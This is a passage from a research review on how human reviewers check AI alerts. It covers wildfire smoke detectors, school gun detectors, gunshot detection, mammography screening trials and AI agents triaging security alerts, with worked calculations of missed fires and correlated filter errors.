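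In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to keep people from trusting an AI too much. About 200 people made decisions about food with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who simply saw the answer and an explanation, but they liked the designs less. The participants were ordinary internet users, and nothing urgent depended on their answers.

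People who make their own judgement before seeing the AI's can still switch to a wrong answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants interpreted X-ray examinations, then saw the AI's verdict and a heatmap of the areas behind it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points. All participants answered before seeing the verdict, so the experiment can't show whether accuracy would have fallen further if they had seen it at the start.

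Reviewers who see only flagged images know the detector's answer before they judge an image. An agency could mix in unflagged images and show the detector's box around suspected smoke only after the reviewer has responded. But this would add work, and without the box a reviewer may take much longer to find a faint plume on a distant ridge. The method suits training sessions or uncertain alerts better than a busy afternoon.

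### Explanations that make checking cheap

An explanation can help a reviewer find an error, or it can make a wrong answer sound convincing. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that the effect depends on how much effort checking takes. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. They helped little when the maze was easy or the explanation was hard to follow.

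That fits the earlier finding by Manzey and colleagues that people check most alarms when a check takes only seconds. It also explains why a box or heatmap alone may not help reviewers much. Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows where the AI found something but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more persuasive. A box around a grey smudge has the same weakness. Earlier frames from the same camera would make the alert much easier to check, because they show how the smudge has moved.

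Dratsch suggested other safeguards to RSNA, including showing users the AI's confidence and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His mammography experiment didn't test either.

### Varied reliability and practice without the aid

The 1993 cockpit experiment suggests that people watch an automated system more closely when its reliability varies. No agency should make its detector worse on purpose, because real fires would go unreported, but it could get some of the same effect by mixing recorded examples of the detector's mistakes into the images reviewers check. It is unknown whether occasional test images would keep people as alert as real changes in reliability do.

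Practice without the aid has better support, though the evidence comes from other professions and is mostly observational. Gan and Gan cite a simulator study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew an approach by hand. US rules already require nuclear reactor operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning to the job.

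A smoke reviewer would learn little from a quarterly shift on the raw feeds, because there might be no fires to find. Recorded sequences of real fires, with the detector's boxes removed and plenty of fog and dust mixed in, would give more practice per hour. The agency could also use them to test whether its staff could still find smoke if the detector failed.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or override the system's output, and to remain aware that they may tend to rely on it too much, which is known as automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

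In Skitka's second experiment, explaining the problem reduced commission errors but not omission errors, so awareness is a modest requirement. Gan and Gan note that the Act also doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

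The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These dates may have changed, so they are worth checking against the current consolidated text of the Act.

The listed uses include AI that dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities. A smoke detector that ranks fires for dispatch probably counts, but one that only sends images to a reviewer may not. The California and Australian networks described earlier operate outside the EU.

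### Wildfire reviewers

No published study seems to have measured over-reliance among people who check wildfire alerts. The three laboratory members who looked for smoke in the SmokeyNet tests didn't see the detector's answer, so the tests couldn't show whether it would have swayed them.

The other experiments suggest that wildfire reviewers are more likely to trust the detector too much when it is silent than to believe its false alarms. In the California example, ten of every eleven alerts were false, so reviewers constantly see the detector make mistakes. The aids in the cockpit and mammography experiments were right far more often. But a smoke detector's silence is almost always correct, so anyone who also watches the raw feed has little reason to keep looking. The prediction about false alarms is less certain where analysts or software have already removed most of them, because a dispatcher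 who receives only confirmed alerts may accept the occasional wrong one without checking it.

An agency could test this with recorded footage, using Kim and colleagues' design. Two groups of reviewers would judge the same images, including fires that the detector missed and fog that it flagged. Each group would see the detector's output for a different half of the images, then swap halves a few weeks later. The agency would need roughly 300 judgements of false alarms with the detector's output and 300 without it to detect a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of false alarms that reviewers confirm. Ten reviewers could provide these by each judging 30 false alarms under each condition, or somewhat more to allow for differences between reviewers.

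## What errors can the human check add?

A reviewer can dismiss a real fire that the detector found. If a detector catches 95% of fires and the reviewer confirms 90% of the true alerts, crews hear about 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of fires. Out of 1,000 fires, the detector misses 50 and the reviewer dismisses another 95, so the check nearly triples the number of misses.

A better detector can't fully make up for this, because this reviewer would confirm only 90% of fires even if the detector caught every one. If a company's analysts and then a dispatcher check each alert, and each confirms 90% of the true alerts they see, the share of fires confirmed falls to 77%.

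The calculation assumes that the reviewer gets one chance to confirm each fire. A growing plume may set off another alert on the next sweep, and if the reviewer's two judgements were independent, the reviewer would confirm 99% of the fires that raised two alerts. The judgements probably aren't independent, because someone who has just decided that a smudge is fog will expect fog again. Some systems also withhold the second alert. After sending an alert, the Southern California detector described earlier sent no more from that camera until an hour had passed without detectable smoke, so if the reviewer wrongly dismissed the first alert, the detector could have sent no others while the fire grew.

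### The 2010 Australian trial

The best field evidence on wrongly dismissed fires comes from a trial held after Australia's Black Saturday fires of February 2009. Matthews and colleagues tested three camera systems from March to May 2010, near Tumut in New South Wales and in the Otway Ranges in Victoria. FireWatch and Forest Watch scanned images for smoke automatically, and the companies' operators checked each alert before reporting it. EYEfi had no automatic detection at the time, so its staff aimed the camera at some fires by hand.

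The cameras near Tumut stood on a fire tower staffed by an experienced lookout. The researchers lit 12 small fires in the area and tried to keep them secret. Crews made no radio call before lighting a fire, and the lookout reported smoke by telephone so that the camera operators wouldn't overhear.

Six of the fires were in forest. The lookout saw all six, between 9 and 25 minutes after ignition. FireWatch reported one of them, 35 minutes after the lookout did, when the fire was five times larger. Forest Watch reported none, although poles on the tower partly blocked its view of one.

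The other six were blackberry patches and windrows, which are long piles of logging debris. FireWatch and Forest Watch each reported three. The lookout also saw three, but two of those had been burning since the previous night, when the tower was empty. EYEfi's staff located one.

The cameras did better on large fires. FireWatch reported 12 of the 15 planned burns that Victoria's land agency lit. They did much worse on farmers' fires. Of the 47 recorded near Tumut while the lookout was on duty, the lookout reported 45, FireWatch five and Forest Watch two. Many of these farmers' fires were far beyond the cameras' design range of about 15 km.

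In Victoria, the two automatic systems together reported 181 separate burns over about five weeks, but both systems reported only 18 of them. If the systems missed burns independently, that overlap implies FireWatch found about 21% of all burns and Forest Watch about 16%. The true shares were probably lower, because both systems find large burns easily, which increases the overlap.

Matthews and colleagues concluded that false alarms were not a problem because the operators had recognised them and reported none, but the operators appear to have reported at least two. Each automatic system reported one of the night fires 10 or 15 minutes before anyone lit it, probably because of vehicle headlights, and the results count both reports as detections. The researchers also had no permit or lookout record for more than half of FireWatch's reports in Victoria, so they could not check those reports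 against either source.

### Ten fires the operators dismissed

The trial tested each system as a whole, so it couldn't show whether a missed fire was the software's error or the operator's. Afterwards, the researchers told the companies when and where the fires had started, and FireWatch searched the alerts its operators had dismissed.

FireWatch failed to report 16 burns. Its software raised correct alerts for ten of them, but operators dismissed those alerts. For three more, the software flagged smoke from a different burn. One had only a false alarm nearby, and two had no alert.

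Five of the ten dismissed burns were research fires near Tumut. Adding them to the trial's results separates the software's performance from the operators'.

| Research fires | Lookout saw | FireWatch's software flagged | FireWatch's operators reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 lit while the lookout was on duty | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 lit while the tower was empty | 2, the next morning | 3 | 3 |
| All 12 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

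The software flagged 75% of the fires and the operators confirmed 44% of those, so FireWatch reported 33% of all the fires. While the lookout was on duty, the software did almost as well as the lookout, and it flagged two blackberry fires that the lookout didn't see. Operators who dismiss anything doubtful pass on few false alarms, which may be why the trial had so few.

There are several reasons for caution. The numbers are tiny, and one of the nine flags was apparently for headlights. FireWatch did the search itself, knowing where to look. The published summary doesn't give the times of the ten alerts, so some may have come too late to help. Matthews and colleagues considered some of the dismissals sensible because foresters had lit many windrows close together within two days, and the operators had already reported the first ones.

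The trial is also 16 years old, and it took place in mild weather. Heavy rain had fallen beforehand, and the research fires spread slowly. Only one wildfire broke out, and FireWatch reported it 43 minutes after someone phoned it in. Under drier summer conditions, a fire might burn up to seven times as much land in its first hour, which would produce more smoke to see. But the most dangerous days are often hazy with dust, which hides smoke and would probably give operators more false alarms to sort out.

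Matthews, Sullivan and colleagues (2012), in *Field evaluation of two image-based wildland fire detection systems*, call operator skill an important factor in every system's performance. In an earlier report, they also suggested that camera images may show too little for even a skilled operator to recognise faint smoke. More training would improve operators' skill, but recognising smoke that the images don't show clearly enough would require better cameras.

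Newer detectors and reviewers may do much better. Forest Fire Management Victoria's *Testing AI's potential for early bushfire detection* describes a trial of AI cameras that began in the 2023–24 fire season, including one on Peters Hill, which was also a site in the 2010 trial. Searching the dismissed alerts from the newer trial for real fires would show whether reviewers still reject so many.

### Why people miss rare targets

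People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search images somewhat like luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people give up each search sooner after a long run of correct "no" answers. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people also look at fewer objects and want stronger evidence before they report a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention.

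The effect can be much larger when targets are extremely rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from a phone game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Professionals can also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 together. According to HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% in the later session. Wolfe told WBUR (2011) that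 the difference between the two rates mattered, and that the 30% shouldn't be taken as a measure of the hospital's performance. Some of the difference could be because radiologists read more carefully when they know they are being tested.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff found that some laboratory misses came from hasty key presses. Twenty people looked for a tool among other objects, and half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of the images contained a tool, people without this key missed 31% of the tools. People with it missed 27% at first, but only 10% after their corrections.

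Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity doesn't raise the miss rate when people can correct themselves. That may be too strong. People with the correction key still missed 10% of rare tools and 4% of common ones, and with only ten people in the group, a real difference could easily go undetected. Fleck and Mitroff also doubt that haste explains radiologists' misses, since a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while their participants took less than three seconds per image. They cite a radiology study that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy.

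A smoke reviewer who sees only alerts has an easier task than someone watching the raw feed. In the California example, about one image in a million showed a new fire, but one alert in eleven was real. The box also shows the reviewer where to look, so they should be less likely to stop searching too early, though they may still want too much evidence before confirming a fire.

Some of that caution is reasonable. Suppose a certain kind of smudge is ten times as common among true alerts as among false ones. If half of all alerts are real, an alert with this smudge has a 91% chance of being a fire. If 10 of 110 alerts are real, the chance is 50%, and in a foggy hour with one fire and 180 false alerts, it is 5%. So a reviewer is right to trust the same smudge less in that foggy hour. But a 5% chance was enough to justify another look in all three earlier cost examples, so the reviewer should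 keep watching the smudge rather than dismiss it.

### Wrong dismissals leave no record

Crews report back on the alerts that reviewers confirm, but usually nobody checks the alerts that reviewers dismiss. If someone later phones in a fire that a reviewer dismissed, the agency will credit the caller in its records and may count the fire as one the detector missed. FireWatch's ten dismissed alerts are known only because researchers and land agencies had lit the fires on purpose and recorded their times and locations.

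An agency that judges reviewers by what crews find may therefore reward the wrong ones. Suppose two reviewers each get 10 true alerts and 100 false ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B, more sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Fires confirmed | 9 | 6 |
| False alarms confirmed | 5 | 1 |
| Confirmed alerts that were real | 64% | 86% |
| Fires dismissed | 1 | 4 |

Reviewer B looks better in the first three rows, which come from crews' reports. The figures in the last row matter most, but they don't appear in any report.

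Wrong dismissals can also affect the detector if its developers train it on reviewers' answers. Reviewer A would label 96 alerts "not smoke", and only one of those labels would be wrong, but reviewers are most likely to make mistakes with faint, early smoke. If four of the ten fires were faint and the reviewer dismissed one of them, a quarter of the faint fires would be mislabeled. The detector could learn to give such plumes low scores, and then reviewers would never see them.

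No published study seems to have measured this in a smoke detector. California's system learns from the fires that officials confirm, according to its director, but public accounts don't make clear whether it also learns from dismissals. A cautious developer could leave dismissed alerts out of the training data until someone has compared them with later fire reports.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

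A correct dismissal doesn't help if the people who respond never hear about it. In October 2025, a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, put an empty snack bag in his pocket. Omnilert, which scans the school's camera images for guns, flagged him. According to The Baltimore Banner, the school district's security staff reviewed the alert, saw no weapon and cancelled it. The principal, who had also received the alert, didn't know it had been cancelled. She told the school's police officer, who called the county police.

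Officers pointed guns at the student, handcuffed him and searched him. *Baltimore County Orders Retraining After AI Gun Alert Misreads Doritos*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, gives a timeline from district records. The alert came at 7:04 p.m., and staff had cancelled it by 7:06. The principal reported it at 7:17, and police arrived at about 7:23.

Omnilert and the district both said the technology had worked as intended, The Baltimore Banner reported. Omnilert told CNN that its system is meant to pass possible threats to people for review, according to KRDO. The reviewers made the right decision within about two minutes. But the principal got the alert before they had finished, and 11 minutes later the cancellation apparently still hadn't reached her.

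The district planned to retrain staff. It expects administrators to work directly with the central security office during an incident, so a phone call to that office would probably have prevented the police response. Retraining may make such a call more likely, but the procedure would still depend on a worried principal remembering to make it.

### A clarinet in Florida

In December 2025, human reviewers confirmed a false alarm at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. A detection system called ZeroEyes had flagged what looked like a man with a gun but was a student with a clarinet. The reviewers confirmed it as a possible threat and alerted the police, and the school went into lockdown, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2025). News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025) adds that the student was wearing camouflage and, according to the police report, holding the instrument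 like a shouldered rifle.

The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) reports that an officer next searched classrooms and found nobody. Dispatchers then looked more closely at the image and told the officer that the rifle might be a band instrument. The officer went to the band room, where students were hiding.

So a second look at the same image caught the mistake, but only after the lockdown had begun. The reviewers' decision may still have been reasonable. Ignoring a real gunman could lead to many deaths, so under the cost rule described earlier, even a small chance of a gun justifies a response. A reviewer who follows that rule will sometimes send police in response to a harmless object, such as a clarinet. The two school cases show how a human check can miss an error or be bypassed, but they don't show how often this happens.

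### Gunshot alerts in New York and Chicago

Gunshot detection has produced larger numbers. ShotSpotter's own reviewers check each recording before police receive an alert. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024) reports that only 13% of the alerts in an audit were confirmed shootings. The share ranged from 8% to 20% across the months audited, according to the Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*. Chicago's Office of Inspector General reported in 2021 that police found evidence of a gun crime after about 9% of more than 50,000 alerts.

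SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, replied that the New York audit used the wrong metrics, Smart Cities Dive reports. It argues that an unconfirmed alert isn't necessarily false. Someone can fire a gun without hitting anyone, and officers may find no witness or shell casing. The objection is fair, so 13% is the lowest the system's precision could have been. The 51 unconfirmed incidents in Cal Fire's 2023 pilot are similarly ambiguous, because a small fire can go out before a crew finds it.

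The objection doesn't show that the unconfirmed alerts were gunshots, either. A city could learn more by firing guns and setting off fireworks at known times and places, then recording which sounds the reviewers passed on to police.

The New York contract may also have influenced the reviewers. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that ShotSpotter usually met its performance targets, but that the targets focused on missed incidents and didn't measure how many alerts led to confirmed shootings. The comptroller's office later said that the contract had no penalty for false alarms, which gave the company an incentive to report too much. A fire agency that counts only wasted trips gives its reviewers the opposite incentive, to report too little.

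### Planted tests

An agency can measure wrong dismissals by mixing recorded fires into the alerts that reviewers check. Many countries require airports to run a similar test, in which software adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test. In the United States, screeners who fall below a monthly standard must take extra training.

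Planted targets can also reduce misses of real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes. A T appeared in 25 of 250 ordinary trials. The students found more of these targets when the researchers added trials with feedback, either as 50 planted targets spread throughout the task or as a single block in which half the trials had a target. They still raised false alarms in fewer than 2.2% of the trials without a target.

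In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit of planting targets depended on how often they matched the real one. Planting large, obvious smoke columns might therefore do little to help reviewers catch the faint plumes they are most likely to dismiss. Becker and colleagues' results also suggest that planted targets help by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone.

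Adding 50 planted targets meant that a quarter of all trials contained one. To reach the same share in the California example, an agency would have to add about 23 recorded fires a day to the 110 alerts, or roughly one for each command centre. After 100 such tests, the agency could estimate to within about six percentage points what share of true alerts its reviewers confirm. A reviewer who saw one test per shift would need 100 shifts for an equally precise estimate, so the method is better for judging a team than an individual.

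Evidence from other experiments, none of which involved smoke, is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that when Wolfe and colleagues gave people bursts of frequent targets with feedback, false alarms rose too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

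A system that plants alerts also needs a reliable way to stop them before they reach a crew. In the mammography experiment, anyone who found cancer on a planted scan learned immediately that the cancer wasn't real, so no one wasted time trying to reach the patient's doctor. A smoke system should likewise notify reviewers that a fire was planted as soon as they confirm it.

Simply making reviewers slow down seems less promising. Becker and colleagues list several methods that failed to remove the low-prevalence effect, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which areas they hadn't looked at. A button to undo a dismissal would be easy to add, though, and Fleck and Mitroff's results suggest that it would let reviewers correct some hasty clicks.

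### Second readers

Whether a second reviewer reduces misses depends on how the agency combines the two reviewers' answers. The table shows results for a hypothetical detector that catches 95% of fires and hypothetical reviewers who each confirm 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones, independently of each other.

| Rule | Fires reported | False alarms confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 85.5% | 5% |
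| Two reviewers, either can confirm | 94% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, both must confirm | 77% | 0.25% |

Requiring both to agree sounds careful, but it nearly doubles the share of true alerts that are dismissed, from 10% to 19%.

Letting either reviewer confirm an alert recovers most of the lost fires but doubles the number of needless trips. The real gain would be smaller, because two people looking at the same blurred image tend to make the same mistake. Becker and colleagues report mixed results across studies on whether a second searcher reduces the low-prevalence effect, and in the cockpit experiments described earlier, pairs overlooked about as many events as people working alone.

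Checking everything twice nearly doubles the work. An agency could instead send a second reviewer only the dismissed alerts that had high scores or that the first reviewer marked as doubtful. The second reviewer should judge each alert before seeing the first reviewer's decision, and ideally look at images from another camera.

### Checking what reviewers dismissed

The simplest audit compares every dismissed alert with the fires that agencies later learn about, as FireWatch did after the Australian trial. It needs only the time and direction of each alert and the time and place of each fire. Matching by direction is safer than matching by estimated location, because distance estimates from a single camera can be far off. The Australian systems placed some fires up to 18 km from their actual location, often because a ridge hid the base of the smoke.

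This comparison can't find fires that nobody reported. To find those, someone has to recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts, using the later frames. If one in 96 dismissed alerts is a fire, a person who rechecks ten a day will find one about every ten days. The agency, rather than the company that sells the detector, should choose the sample and publish the result.

### Cancellations that reach everyone

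A rule that cancellations go to everyone who received the alert, through the same channel, could have prevented the police response in Baltimore County. The system could also show the alert's current status to anyone who opens it and require each recipient to acknowledge the cancellation.

The channel used to send alerts and cancellations can also cause delays, and a crew may have already left by the time a cancellation arrives. In the Australian trial, text message delays varied so much that the researchers couldn't use the messages to measure reporting times. Matthews and colleagues advised against relying on texts or e-mail for first alerts.

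The alternative is to hold every alert until a reviewer has checked it. The principal would then never have seen the false alert, but she would have learned about a real gunman up to two minutes later. A fire agency that sends crews a provisional "possible smoke, checking" notice faces the same trade-off on a smaller scale, and it must follow up each notice to confirm or cancel it.

Cancellations can also be wrong. If the cancellation message includes the image and the reviewer's reason, such as "dust behind a tractor", a crew member who can see the hillside can object.

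## Can AI take over part of the checking?

Software could probably do some of a reviewer's work, such as comparing a suspicious image with earlier frames. A *second filter* is another model that discards likely false alarms before people see them. An *evidence gatherer* collects earlier images, satellite readings or log records and leaves the decision to the reviewer. Under *automatic handling*, software closes alerts or starts a response on its own, and people audit a sample afterwards. If a second filter wrongly discards an alert about a real fire, nobody sees it unless someone checks the discards, whereas the reviewer still sees the alert when an evidence gatherer makes an error.

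### Two filters that make the same mistakes

If two filters would each pass 10% of false alarms on their own, and their errors are independent, then using one after the other lets through 10% of 10%, or 1%. If fog causes both filters to make the same mistakes on the same images, 10% still get through, because the second filter removes none of the false alarms that the first one passed.

Most pairs of filters probably fall in between. Suppose 20 of 100 false alarms are caused by fog, and each filter passes 40% of those but only 2.5% of the other 80. Each filter still passes ten alarms in total. Even if their mistakes are otherwise unrelated, about 3.25 alarms get through both (20 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 80 × 0.025 × 0.025), nearly all of them caused by fog. If the filters were fully independent, only one would get through.

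Alerts about real fires must also pass both filters. If each filter passes 90% of true alerts and their errors are independent, 81% get through. If both reject the same true alerts, 90% get through. So when the filters make the same mistakes, the second one removes fewer false alarms but also rejects fewer true alerts. The table applies this to the California example of ten fires and 100 false alarms a day.

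| Filters | Fires passed | False alarms passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Two, independent mistakes | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |
| Two, identical mistakes | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Two, fooled by the same fog but losing fires independently | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |

In the bottom row, the second filter misses almost one more fire a day and removes no false alarms. This could easily happen if every model classifies fog as smoke, while a faint plume scores just above one model's threshold and just below another's.

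Models built in different ways can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two fast classifiers with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, at grading text. On the wrong answers that one classifier was most confident about, the language models made the same mistake 96% of the time. Independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. Passing the classifiers' uncertain cases to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single model, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer.

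Neither study used images, so two smoke models could share more or fewer mistakes than these studies found. But a second model given the same picture as the first still lacks any information the picture doesn't show. A filter that uses a camera at another site, or a heat-sensing satellite, is more likely to make different mistakes.

### General-purpose models as smoke checkers

General-purpose models that accept images are candidates for a second filter because an agency wouldn't have to train them. *SmokeBench* (Qi, Li and Barnes, 2025) tested whether six of them could tell if images from fixed cameras in Southern California showed smoke. The best, GPT-4o, detected smoke in 76% of the 5,046 images that contained it. It found 93% of the largest plumes but 53% of the smallest, and another model found 4% of the smallest.

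The paper gives results for images without smoke only for the four models that anyone can download. Three of them were right at least 98% of the time, and the fourth was right about half the time. Without the same figure for GPT-4o, it is hard to know how much of its 76% came from a tendency to answer yes.

Qi and colleagues also asked general-purpose models to draw a box around the smoke. Their boxes scored zero on a standard measure of overlap with the true location, where 1 is a perfect match. A small detector built for smoke scored 0.77. The general-purpose models could not replace a detector, but this result doesn't rule out using one to judge a box that a detector has drawn.

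*AI4Fire* tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The six main models found 51% to 64% of 112 smoke frames when given one image. When also given an earlier, smoke-free frame from the same camera, they found 55% to 74% and flagged 0% to 6% of 84 clear frames.

In the first version of this test, a model could in principle have told smoke frames from clear ones by comparing the times printed on the images. The earlier frame came 44 to 80 minutes before the smoke frames but only 9 to 30 minutes before the clear ones. A second version, run on 168 of the frames, used matching gaps and blacked out the times. The earlier frame still helped, but less. The six models together found 65% of smoke frames with it and 58% without it. GPT-6 Astra improved from 66% to 77%, while Llama 4 Maverick got slightly worse.

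A filter that made a final decision from one frame at the original rates would discard between a quarter and nearly half of the fires. It might do better in practice, because fires that have already triggered a detector probably have more visible smoke than the average test frame. A live network also provides more frames. All six models were least accurate in the first ten minutes after smoke appeared, so a filter that checked later frames could detect a plume at minute 15 that it had missed at minute 5, provided the first rejection didn't close the alert.

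The false-alarm figures are harder to apply to a second filter. The clear frames in the test were ordinary views from the 40 minutes before a fire, but the clear frames reaching a second filter would all be ones that a detector had already wrongly flagged. A model that flags 2% of ordinary hillside images might pass half of the false alerts caused by fog.

All the frames came from 17 fires, and frames from the same fire tend to be easy or hard together, so the test provides less evidence than 196 independent images would. It also left out the first three minutes of each plume. The test had no human comparison, and although three laboratory members found 74% of smoke images in the SmokeyNet tests described earlier, those were different images.

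No published study seems to have put a general-purpose model into a live camera network's alert queue. An agency could learn a lot without a live trial by running a model on its stored alerts, including the ones reviewers dismissed, and comparing the model's answers with later fire reports.

### Fewer readers for low-risk mammograms

The best evidence that AI can safely reduce human checking comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI gave each scan a risk score and helped radiologists look for cancers. Low- and intermediate-risk scans went to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

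*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans in a breast screening trial went to a single reader. That is an average of 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, or 45% fewer, which is close to the 44.2% reduction in reading workload that the trial measured. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, with no significant increase in false positives.

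The trial's main outcome was *interval cancers*, because finding more cancers doesn't show how many the radiologists missed. Doctors diagnose interval cancers after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. They are like fires that a caller reports after the cameras raised no alert. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

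ecancer describes this as a 12% reduction. The difference could easily be chance, because the trial's results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. What the researchers set out to show was that the AI-supported rate was not more than 20% higher, and the trial did show that. Sensitivity was also higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

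MASAI supports dropping the second reader for most scans, but not the first, because a radiologist still looked at every scan. The trial also can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the AI's help during reading, which may account for many of the extra cancers found, so an agency that copied only the risk scores might not get the same result. AJMC notes that the trial was also limited to one country and one round of screening, and that its results might have been different with less experienced radiologists.

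Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, added AI as an independent third reader and compared what different combinations of readers would have found. One radiologist plus AI detected about 4% more cancers than two radiologists. AI alone detected about 2% fewer, a difference small enough to count as no worse by the study's standard. But two radiologists also read every scan, and a panel of people discussed any scan the AI flagged, so the AI-alone result doesn't show what would happen if no people checked the scans.

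For wildfire, the closest equivalent would be a system where a company's analysts and a dispatcher both check alerts, and AI selects which alerts can skip one of the two checks. This would not apply to a smoke network with only one check, since there is no second check to remove.

### Closing security alerts automatically

Security companies already sell software that investigates alerts without a person. *CORTEX* (2025) notes that firms such as Radiant Security and Dropzone AI advertise complete investigations and large gains in speed. The number of real attacks the software closes as harmless matters more to a buyer.

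Some developers report very good results for their own systems. *Carbon Filter* (2024) reports that a filter already in use with a company's customers removes 82% of false alerts and wrongly discards at most 0.1% of malicious ones. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that an AI agent recognised 461 of 475 real threats but dismissed only 234 of 319 false alarms. The two systems handled different alerts, so these results don't show which is better.

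Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues found much higher miss rates in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). They replayed four days of recorded network activity that included an attack, and gave AI agents 1,247 alerts to investigate. Agents with five common designs dismissed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

The agents' search records showed why. When a search for related activity returned nothing, agents often treated that as evidence that the alert was harmless, although they might have searched in the wrong place. Asking agents to review their own answers made their decisions less accurate. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. Agents also searched no more before dismissing an alert than before passing it on, even though a dismissal ends the investigation.

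Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second reasons separately and challenges it, and a third decides. The third agent requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. This system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people.

That is a large improvement, but the test may have been easier than real work. Two detection rules, both for web-server errors, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A one-line filter that forwarded every alert from those two rules would have missed only five attack alerts, or 2.2%. The failures of the five common designs are more informative, because those designs missed many attacks that followed this simple pattern.

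People may not catch the AI's wrong dismissals even if they see them. Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested the company's tool for sorting e-mails that employees have reported as suspicious in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. He randomly assigned 167 security analysts to sort 25 e-mails each, with or without the AI's help, and planted some wrong verdicts.

| AI's verdict | Analysts who saw it got the e-mail wrong | Analysts without AI got it wrong |
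|---|---|---|
| Malicious, but harmless | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, but malicious | 46% | 17% |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the one in the second row almost certainly isn't. Bono concludes that analysts add little by reviewing e-mails the AI has cleared, and that the AI should therefore close them automatically. The product already does this, but the experiment only calculated its effect.

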